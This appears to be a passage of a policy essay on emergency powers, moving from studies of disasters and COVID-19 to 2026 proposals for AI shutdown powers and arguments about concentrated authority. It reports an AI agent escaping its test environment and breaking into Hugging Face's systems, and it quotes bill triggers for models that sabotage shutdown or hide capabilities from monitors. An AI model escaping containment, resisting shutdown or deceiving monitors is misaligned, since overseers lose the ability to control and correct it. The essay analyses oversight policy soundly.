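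Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments with generous emergency powers use disasters for other purposes. They found that regulation and public spending rose more after large disasters in those countries, and that governments committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They also found almost no correlation between how prone a country is to disasters and how generous its emergency clauses are.

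The study found the same link between emergency powers and deaths whether or not the government had actually declared an emergency. This makes it harder to accept that the powers caused the deaths, because the effect should then be larger when a government could use them. Countries whose constitutions let the government suspend rights may instead have other problems that lead to deaths, such as an unaccountable civil service or badly enforced building codes. The article is also inconsistent about conflict. Its results section links easier declarations to less conflict after disasters, but its conclusion links them to more. The study is fairly good evidence against the claim that broad powers reliably save lives, but much weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

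Research on human rights is similarly unsettled. Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments repressed their citizens less where the constitution contained emergency provisions. In 2004, Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found that governments committed more abuses during domestic unrest where the provisions placed tighter limits on the executive. It is more plausible that countries with a history of abuse write stricter rules, and the abuse continues anyway, than that strict limits cause torture. If so, the finding shows that strict clauses often fail to prevent abuse, but not that a country would do better without them.

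### The pandemic

COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, which made it easier to compare how governments behaved in the same crisis. A government could behave well under a declared emergency or badly without one, so the most useful measurements came from V-Dem, which tracked violations of democratic standards instead of just counting declarations. Its researchers looked for emergency measures without a time limit, discrimination, violent enforcement, restrictions on parliaments and the media, official disinformation, and breaches of rights that a government may never suspend. In Angola, for example, police enforcing the lockdown killed at least seven people, most of them children, according to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

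Seraphine Maerz and colleagues (2020) found no sign in the V-Dem data that these violations had saved lives. Governments that censor the news may also hide deaths, but this would have made the worst violators look more successful than they were, so it cannot explain the result. A more serious problem is that some governments may have taken harsher measures because their outbreaks were worse, which would hide any benefit. The finding also concerns violations such as censorship, and does not show that lockdowns or other lawful restrictions were useless.

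The pandemic's effect on democracy itself is harder to measure. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a policy brief from 2020, warned that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline. It cited Lührmann and Rooney as showing that leaders "frequently" abuse emergencies, a stronger claim than that emergencies and decline are associated. According to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, V-Dem's 2026 report counted 44 countries in decline, 28 of which had been democracies when the decline began. But the 44 include countries whose decline started well before the pandemic and ten whose decline V-Dem first identified in 2025, so the total cannot confirm the warning.

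### The ratchet effect

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, made the ratchet effect famous in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his version, government shrinks after a crisis but stays larger than it would have been without one, partly because officials and businesses that benefit from the new programmes defend them. Higgs was more concerned with the reach of government than its budget. His examples include the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Franklin Roosevelt used to close the banks in 1933, during peacetime.

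Testing the ratchet theory requires an estimate of what would have happened without the crisis, which a before-and-after comparison does not provide. Government spending was growing in most rich countries for much of the twentieth century anyway, which is part of Posner and Vermeule's objection.

American federal spending shows why the evidence is mixed. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, and was still about $2.9 billion in 1925, more than twice the prewar level after adjusting for inflation. But roughly $0.9 billion of the 1925 total was interest, mostly on war debt, which is a cost of the war rather than a new power. After the Second World War, spending at first fell almost back to its prewar share of national output. It was about 10 percent in 1940, more than 40 percent in 1944, and about 11 percent in 1948.

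Budgets are also a poor measure of emergency powers, since a law that allows detention without trial costs very little. A better study would take every emergency measure from a large group of countries, including forgotten ones, and record whether each one expired on time, was renewed, or became permanent. It would then compare them with laws passed in ordinary years. Bjørnskov and Voigt list the time a country takes to return to its earlier condition among the questions that still need research. Nobody has shown whether emergencies more often leave governments with lasting powers or lead to stricter limits on those powers. France's 2017 security law is an example of the first outcome, while India and the United States both tightened their emergency laws in the 1970s after governments had abused or neglected the old ones.

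### Rare and extreme emergencies

All these studies estimate averages, and most of the emergencies they cover are floods, riots and terrorist attacks. Between 1974 and 2016 no established democracy faced a nuclear attack or an epidemic that killed a large part of its population, so we can infer almost nothing about such an event from the 75 percent figure. A catastrophe might unite the parties and make abuse less likely, or it might destroy the courts and newspapers that would have exposed the abuse.

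More data of the same kind would not help much, because there are so few relevant cases. Suppose historians agreed on three truly comparable emergencies, one of which ended in dictatorship. By the usual statistical standard, this record would be compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

The benefits of emergency powers are just as hard to estimate in extreme cases. A state that survives a catastrophe using such powers might have survived without them, and one that falls might have fallen with or without them. The disaster study does not resolve this problem, because it measures deaths in countries whose governments kept functioning.

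## Proposals for emergency powers over AI, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain were asking for an emergency shutdown power over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This power would give a government legal authority to order a company to stop or restrict an AI model immediately. Statistics about floods, riots and coups give lawmakers little guidance on how to write such a power, but they can ask the same five questions of an AI bill as of any other emergency law.

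### Reporting rules and the Gladstone report

In August 2023 President Joe Biden declared a national emergency over American investment in sensitive Chinese technologies, including AI. In October he issued an executive order that covered domestic AI developers. Part of the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute for securing military supplies that also lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the results of safety tests, and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

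The order created a duty to report but gave nobody the power to stop a model. Critics objected that a law about wartime production was a poor basis for regulating a new industry, and that Congress should have voted on the rules. Their objection to the method was reasonable, though demanding information is one of the milder uses of the law. Issuing the rules by executive order also made them easy to undo, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

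In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American company, published an action plan that the State Department had commissioned but did not adopt as policy. The plan proposed a new regulator to license the most powerful models and recommended defining the government's emergency powers over AI in law. The reasoning was the usual argument for emergency clauses, that officials who face a fast-moving danger without rules will improvise.

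### June and July 2026

Two years later, in June 2026, the Commerce Department did improvise, placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

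The government had therefore shut down two frontier models without declaring an emergency or formally ordering a shutdown. This fits Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding that governments often use ordinary powers instead of declaring emergencies. The department decided that there was a danger, chose the response and decided when to end it. Companies usually have little recourse in such cases, because the main export control statute exempts most decisions from the usual rules for court review of government agencies. In its favour, the department acted quickly and gave the power back within weeks, though nothing in the episode shows that anyone could have forced it to do so.

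In July an AI agent built on OpenAI's models left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking abilities. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

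### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a shutdown power. The incident drew attention to the bill but probably did not inspire it, since a draft is dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

The first part of the bill is ordinary safety regulation. AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill covers models developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The department would revise these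 definitions annually, so it could extend its own power to more companies.

The second part is the emergency power. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
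- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the third kind requires harm. This is reasonable, because a shutdown power that officials could use only after ten deaths would often come too late. But the fourth kind is so broad that, read literally, it could include a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which limits what the secretary may do about a trivial case but still allows the secretary to act.

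The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom can block the order. The company then has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. Congress receives a report, for which the bill sets no deadline, but does not vote on the order. Information submitted by companies would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might struggle to tell whether an incident had justified the order.

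The most serious omission is an end date. A shutdown order would last until the secretary withdrew it, a court overturned it or Congress passed a law against it. Even the weak limits of the National Emergencies Act, such as yearly renewal, would not apply, because the secretary could issue the order without a declared national emergency.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the larger fine would be roughly 15 times that income. Few companies would risk that fine to test a doubtful order, which makes quick court review more important.

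Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill may not cover the July incident. The agent was being tested, and it used a model that OpenAI had not yet released. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agent got out. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text. Companies often run their most capable models internally before they sell them, and a shutdown power that starts when a model is sold misses that period.

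Supporters stress how little the law now requires. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their own models. Moran said that AI should keep advancing but that people must remain able to control it. These are strong arguments for the first part of the bill, which suspends no checks. They are weaker support for the second part, the shutdown order, because a company that can stop a dangerous model will usually want to. The order matters when a company disagrees with the government about the danger, is slow to act, or fears losing customers to a rival.

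Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

### Britain refuses one power and seeks another

Britain's debate centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services and their suppliers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to give ministers "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models. According to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had helped to compromise an important network, whether it acted by itself or a person used it as a tool. This trigger is narrower than the American loss-of-control scenario because it requires an actual compromise of a network.

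In early September, members of the House of Lords called for a similar power, calling it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government refused on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by*). The government's main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

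The government was right that a British order could not stop a model running in California or recall weights that people had already downloaded. The argument is much weaker in the United States, since American companies develop many of the most advanced models. It is also incomplete in Britain, because Sobel's amendment dealt with AI systems in data centres that damage networks, and switching off such a system could limit the damage even if copies were running abroad. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports a different criticism, that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. A country that depends on a few foreign models will find it hard to switch one off, even when it has the legal power to do so.

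In August the UK government proposed letting ministers order essential services to remove or disable technology that the ministers considered a national security risk (Howse, 2026, *UK essential-services providers face tech supplier curbs under cyber bill tweaks*). In October it added a clause about AI companies. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refused to cooperate. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model.

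A power to inspect is in some ways preferable to an emergency power, because the government can use it before a crisis and need not claim that one exists. But Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, when Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. She also warns that regulation can delay access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. Her complaint about scrutiny is the stronger one, because no emergency in October required Parliament to hurry.

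In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to the lack of any power to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI model. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British law on AI safety and discusses the missing power in a section called "Power to stop". It notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that the company will act. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. The committee had promised in October to assess the cyber bill's new protections, and evidently did not think they had closed the gap.

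The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has put more weight on international agreement. On 30 November he called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is consistent with the refusal in September, because if a British switch is of little use when models run abroad, other countries need switches too.

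### California and the later federal proposals

On 18 November, the day the British committee published its report, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for stricter AI laws in California. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies the recommendations with dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

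The announcement gives the shutdown authority to "the state" without naming an official, a time limit or a reviewer. The legislature would have to settle these points, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). One useful model is California's general emergency law, which lets the two houses of the legislature end a state of emergency by a resolution that the governor cannot veto. Congress has lacked the equivalent power over federal emergencies since *Chadha*. California's legislature may not use its power, however, and it never did during the COVID-19 emergency, which lasted almost three years.

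A proposed ballot measure in California would instead give emergency powers over AI to a commission. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission would certify AI companies each year, delay some increases in their models' capabilities, and issue emergency orders to prevent "imminent catastrophic harm". This is a better trigger than the federal bill's because the commission could act before anyone dies, but only if the danger is both close and very large.

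Congress could still limit what California may do. As first written, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. California wants stricter rules on audits and incident reports, and a state that receives no reports may not learn in time that a model needs to be shut down. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead override only state laws that are less protective than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reported later that month that no bill text had followed.

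Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The speech had no legal effect, because only a president can declare a national emergency. Sanders was asking for ordinary legislation, which would leave checks and balances in place however drastically it affected the industry. A president who declared AI a national emergency would gain access to more than a hundred statutory powers, most of them unrelated to AI.

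### Power over a model and power over people

The June controls and the two most developed American shutdown proposals give different answers to the five questions.

| Question | June export controls | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Commerce Department | Secretary of homeland security | The state |
| Who holds the powers | Commerce Department | Secretary of homeland security | The state |
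| What they may do | Bar foreign nationals from using a model | Restrict or stop a model, or suspend users | Order a shutdown; cap self-improvement |
| How it ends | The department lifts the controls | The secretary withdraws the order, or a court overturns it | Left to legislation |
| Who reviews | Courts, in very few cases | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | Left to legislation |

In both federal columns, the official who finds that there is a danger also holds the power to respond, as German presidents did under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. But a secretary who can switch off a model cannot arrest opponents, dissolve a legislature or close a newspaper. Governments already hold many narrow powers of this kind. For example, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. This did not threaten the constitution, because the order gave them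 control only over an aircraft.

Emergency powers over AI models can also be used against people. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary order a company to suspend individual users the secretary had identified as posing a risk, including a risk of breaking the law or just the company's terms of service. The secretary could do this only in response to a covered incident, but that term is so broad that the limit may have little effect. A journalist or a political campaign could lose access to a tool they used every day, and only the company would have a right to appeal. Congress could remove this danger by limiting emergency orders to the model itself or by giving suspended users their own right to a quick hearing.

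Dependence creates a similar problem. If hospitals, courts and news organisations all rely on one model, an order to stop it affects far more than its developer. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about businesses. A shutdown power that is narrow in law therefore becomes broader in practice as more institutions rely on the model.

One argument for a narrow statute is that a government without one may use a cruder power. The Commerce Department used the power it had, which was over foreign nationals, and American users lost access as well. A president with no specific law on AI could declare a national emergency and use statutes that apply to communications networks or people's assets. A new shutdown law would not automatically rule this out, but under Chachko's authority-matching rule, courts would presume that the shutdown law took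 priority. Congress could make this certain by saying so in the bill.

### Frazier's warning and planning without new powers

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes on AI policy, has warned that fear of AI catastrophes could make emergency powers a habit. American experience gives this warning some support, since Trump's energy emergency, which he linked to AI's demand for electricity, dealt with a slow and foreseeable problem.

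However, legislators can define a power early, and officials can still wait to use it. Legislators who wait for a catastrophe before writing the rules will write them in a panic. Frazier's warning applies most clearly to loose triggers. If a secretary can act whenever a model pursues an unintended goal, officials may soon issue orders over minor faults, and companies and judges may stop asking whether each order is necessary. Much of his concern would be answered if the trigger required serious and imminent harm and each order lapsed after two weeks unless a court extended it. Without judges who can see secret evidence and technical staff who can explain it, the court would probably defer to the secretary every time.

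Much of the preparation for an AI crisis needs no emergency power. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the department consider, when it writes its rules, whether companies should be able to move essential operations to a backup system or an earlier version of a model. Hospitals and power companies could plan and practise this now, as they do for power cuts. The June suspension was an unplanned test, and it showed that Anthropic could not tell which of its users the order covered, a practical fault that no statute would have fixed by itself. If a company can separate its users by country, or disable one dangerous capability and leave the rest running, officials have a milder option than a complete shutdown.

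## Whether an AI crisis could justify permanent concentration of authority

The shutdown powers over AI that lawmakers proposed in 2026 are fairly narrow, and none would suspend a legislature or close a court. A much more radical argument is that some technologies may enable many people to cause a catastrophe, that only a strong central authority could prevent it, and that the danger would never pass. If all of this is true, the authority might have to be permanent, without the usual promise that normal government will return.

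### The case for permanence

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the fullest version of this reasoning. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from circulation, and a few people would destroy cities.

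Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would not be deterred from mass destruction by punishment.

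He thinks the only general protection is a combination of extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what such policing might involve, he describes a society in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. If nobody ever found a defence against the dangerous technology, the world would be "permanently vulnerable", and the surveillance could never safely stop.

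Bostrom also gives a reason to start early. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours before someone used it. Seeing the danger may not be enough to make governments cooperate. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real risk, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

He qualifies this argument heavily. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He doesn't judge whether surveillance or global government would be good overall, and says he has left most of their drawbacks aside. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology could permanently end political progress, and he calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He would start with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of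 biology laboratories.

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, from 2023, makes a more limited case about AI companies. It cites a 5 percent chance, taken from *The Economist*, that AI will exterminate humanity, and points out that airlines would ground whole fleets over such a risk. It proposes that the president use his war powers to take "just enough control" of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He would appoint nonvoting directors to their boards, who could see every internal document on AI development. The order would expire after a year unless the directors identified continuing security concerns and the defence secretary reviewed them. Congress could override it. But it adds that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against him, as Lincoln ignored Taney's.

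Nonvoting directors are a mild measure, and the article does not ask for permanent control. But the expiry date is a weak limit. The government would pay the directors and a cabinet member would review their findings, so the executive would decide whether its own power was still necessary. Powerful AI will probably carry some risk for decades, so the directors could find a reason to renew every year. A president could veto any resolution from Congress to end the order. If he could also ignore the courts, very little would stop him from renewing a one-year order indefinitely.

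### A lasting danger and ordinary law

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. AI does not yet look much like Bostrom's example of glass and batteries, because building a frontier model takes large data centres and specialised chips, which a government can license and inspect without watching everybody. A model that anyone can download is harder to control, since thousands of people may be able to misuse it. Bostrom reasonably warns that targeted controls cover only some dangers and may stop working as a technology becomes cheaper and easier to use.

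If the danger is real and permanent, however, the case for an emergency power is weaker, because the main reason to bypass a legislature is that there is no time for it to vote. A legislature has time to write laws about a danger that lasts 50 years. Bostrom's point about short warnings is a good reason to have equipment, trained staff and legal authority ready in advance, but a legislature can provide all of these in calm conditions. He suggests that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in a quiet period might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. Agamben thought that modern governments already operated under a permanent state of exception, and anyone defending permanently concentrated authority would have to accept that description and argue that the condition is necessary.

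It would also be hard to know whether a permanent emergency power was working. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, observes that most theories of crisis government rely on people approving, after the fact, of drastic measures that ended a danger they had seen. If a government prevents a disaster that experts had only forecast, nobody sees it, and fifty quiet years could mean that the policy worked or that the danger was imaginary. Slate looks for a way to make action on forecasts legitimate rather than concluding that governments must wait for the disaster. One practical answer is for a legislature to approve the measures beforehand and for outside experts to test the forecast regularly.

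A permanent power can also remain under ordinary checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, can order a nuclear plant to shut down at once. In 1987 it ordered the shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The commission's authority has no end date, because reactors remain dangerous for as long as they exist. But Congress wrote its powers and can change them, the Senate confirms its members, and courts can review its orders. A permanent suspension of checks would remove these controls.

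Regulators can also become too close to the industry they regulate, and their independence may depend on whether a president can dismiss their members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner years before the commissioner's term ended. A legislature that creates an AI regulator should not assume that the label "independent" will keep it independent. Still, Congress could pass even drastic restrictions. According to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January to pause advanced AI, though a president could veto any bill.

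### Concentrated authority as a cause of catastrophe

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows how central authority, which the case for permanence treats mainly as protection, could add to the danger. Katzke and Futerman examine whether the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of a race assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and work out what would follow.

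Rival states would have a strong reason to attack the project's data centres or steal its work before it finished, which could start a war between nuclear powers. Developers in a hurry would also have less time to learn how to control what they were building. If the project succeeded, the company, project leader or security officials in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country, which could end the liberal democracy the United States was racing to protect.

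The argument assumes that one state could gain a decisive lead in AI. If AI abilities improve gradually and spread between countries, no state gains such a lead, and each of these dangers shrinks. But people who justify a central project by warning that another country could gain a decisive advantage must also consider the dangers of their own government having one.

However, concentrated power does not always end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent harm must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. It also argues that spreading AI widely is not automatically safe, since powerful abilities may be hard to monitor when many people have them.

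### A model that counts both disasters

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how much depends on whether a society can undo an abuse of power. Suppose that without concentrated authority the world runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 99 percent in any one year and 60.5 percent (0.99^50) over 50 years.

Now suppose that concentrated authority cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.4 percent but adds a 1 percent yearly risk of irreversible abuse, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Both disasters have equal weight in the model. The chance of avoiding both is 0.996 × 0.99, or about 0.986, in one year and 49.5 percent over 50 years. The world is worse off than it would be without concentration, even though the original risk has fallen by more than half. The two options break even when the yearly risk of irreversible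 abuse is about 0.6 percent.

If people could reverse some of the abuses, only the rest would count as irreversible. The table leaves out the harm done before each reversal, so it makes concentration look somewhat better than it should.

| Authority | Share of abuses people can reverse | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Yearly risk of irreversible abuse | Chance of avoiding both for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
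| Dispersed | – | 1% | 0% | 60.5% |
| Concentrated | None | 0.4% | 1% | 49.5% |
| Concentrated | Half | 0.4% | 0.5% | 63.7% |
| Concentrated | Nine tenths | 0.4% | 0.1% | 77.8% |

A concentrated authority with a given chance of abusing its power each year is much worse than dispersed authority if nobody can remove it, but much better if people nearly always can. This counts against making the concentration permanent, because permanently suspending checks removes the elections, courts and legislatures through which people have usually reversed abuses.

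Permanent concentration can be the better choice in this model. If the original danger were 3 percent a year and concentration again removed 60 percent of it, the chance of avoiding both disasters for 50 years would rise from 21.8 to 33.1 percent, even with a 1 percent yearly risk of irreversible abuse. Concentration is also the better choice with the original inputs for anyone who thinks a lasting dictatorship is less than about 70 percent as bad as the catastrophe. Many people would think so if the catastrophe were human extinction, since survivors of a dictatorship would have some hope.

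The New Republic's 5 percent figure, by contrast, would give little support for making concentrated authority permanent. If that is the total risk over 50 years, it comes to about 0.1 percent a year. Even an authority that eliminated this risk would do more harm than good if its own risk of irreversible abuse were above 0.1 percent a year.

Temporary concentration of authority does better when the danger is high for only a short time. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 5 percent for three years and 1 percent afterwards, and that concentrating authority removes 60 percent of that risk but adds a 1 percent yearly risk of irreversible abuse. Over 50 years, a society that never concentrates authority has a 53.5 percent chance of avoiding both disasters. The chance is 56.9 percent if it concentrates authority only for the three dangerous years, and 47.2 percent if it does so permanently.

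Nobody knows the real values. The model also assumes that the two risks are constant and independent, although an unaccountable government might cause a catastrophe itself, for example by starting a war. A very intrusive state might even create more people who want to destroy it. The calculation shows that a large reduction in one risk is not enough to justify concentrating authority, but it can't be used to determine whether doing so is wise.

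### How AI could make abuse harder to reverse

Past rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this dependence spreads power through society even under a dictator. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. The officers who hesitated in Seoul in December 2024 are a more recent example.

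A ruler with AI that could do these jobs might replace reluctant soldiers and officials with systems that obeyed only him. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the work, and he could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him to power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also concludes that AI could replace the coalition of supporters that dictators have needed to run the state and prevent uprisings. It argues that such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely.

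Estimates of reversibility based on history may be too optimistic. Indira Gandhi lost an election, Hungary's voters removed Orbán, and even long dictatorships have usually ended when the ruler died or his supporters deserted him. If AI removes the need for supporters, people may be able to reverse a much smaller share of abuses than they have so far. The model would then count more heavily against concentrating authority, just when dangerous AI made the case for it sound most urgent.

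These authors describe AI that surpasses top human experts and that governments and armies use widely. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that far less advanced AI could transform the American presidency. A president cannot personally supervise nearly three million federal employees, and many of them can delay an order or quietly misread it. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and that "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein says an AI system trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo and recommendation in the government against his likely wishes, and even supply a presidential opinion on subjects he had never considered.

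AI could also remove the limits that staff shortages place on enforcement. Congress has written harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would pursue only serious cases. If software detected every violation, those penalties would apply to minor ones too, without any change in the law.

Rozenshtein thinks the American system has tolerated broad emergency powers partly because emergencies were rare and ended. AI lets foreign adversaries attack power grids and banks more cheaply and more often, so the threat may never recede. In his example, an attack on critical infrastructure ends within 48 hours, but the government never dismantles the network monitoring and financial screening it set up in response. The president's own AI systems might also assess the next threat.

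He is too pessimistic about the courts, which he said defer "almost automatically" when a president cites national security and an emergency. Within four months of his lecture, the Supreme Court had ruled against Trump over both the National Guard in Chicago and his emergency tariffs. But the Court did not decide whether there was an emergency, and a slow ruling is little help against a system that acts in seconds. AI could also strengthen checks if legislators, judges and journalists had their own systems to examine what the government was doing. Whether it does will depend largely on who has access to the best systems.

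### The risk of acting too slowly

Dispersed authority also has dangers, and some people think they are now greater than those of concentrated authority. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that "The AI emergency is upon us". She cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because AI had taken over more of the research. If progress keeps accelerating, a law that takes two years to pass may apply to models that nobody uses any more.

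Dividing control of AI among several developers can also start a race in which each cuts corners for fear of falling behind. Researchers at Forethought, who are among the most worried about concentrated power, accept that a single national AI project could reduce this pressure, spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft. They would still avoid centralisation unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. A single project would have no equally capable developer to inspect its work, and a hidden fault in its models could spread to every institution that relied on them.

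Katzke and Futerman give an invented example of why a state might refuse to wait. The state thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that a rival has a 20 percent chance of building one if it does not. The likely results of the rival building one are a loss of control or domination by the rival, and the state considers all of these outcomes equally disastrous. On these numbers, the state should build. But the example leaves out the risk that the people in control of a successful project at home would abuse their power. If a successful project has more than about an 11 percent chance of leading to such abuse, and the state considers that equally bad, building is the more dangerous choice.

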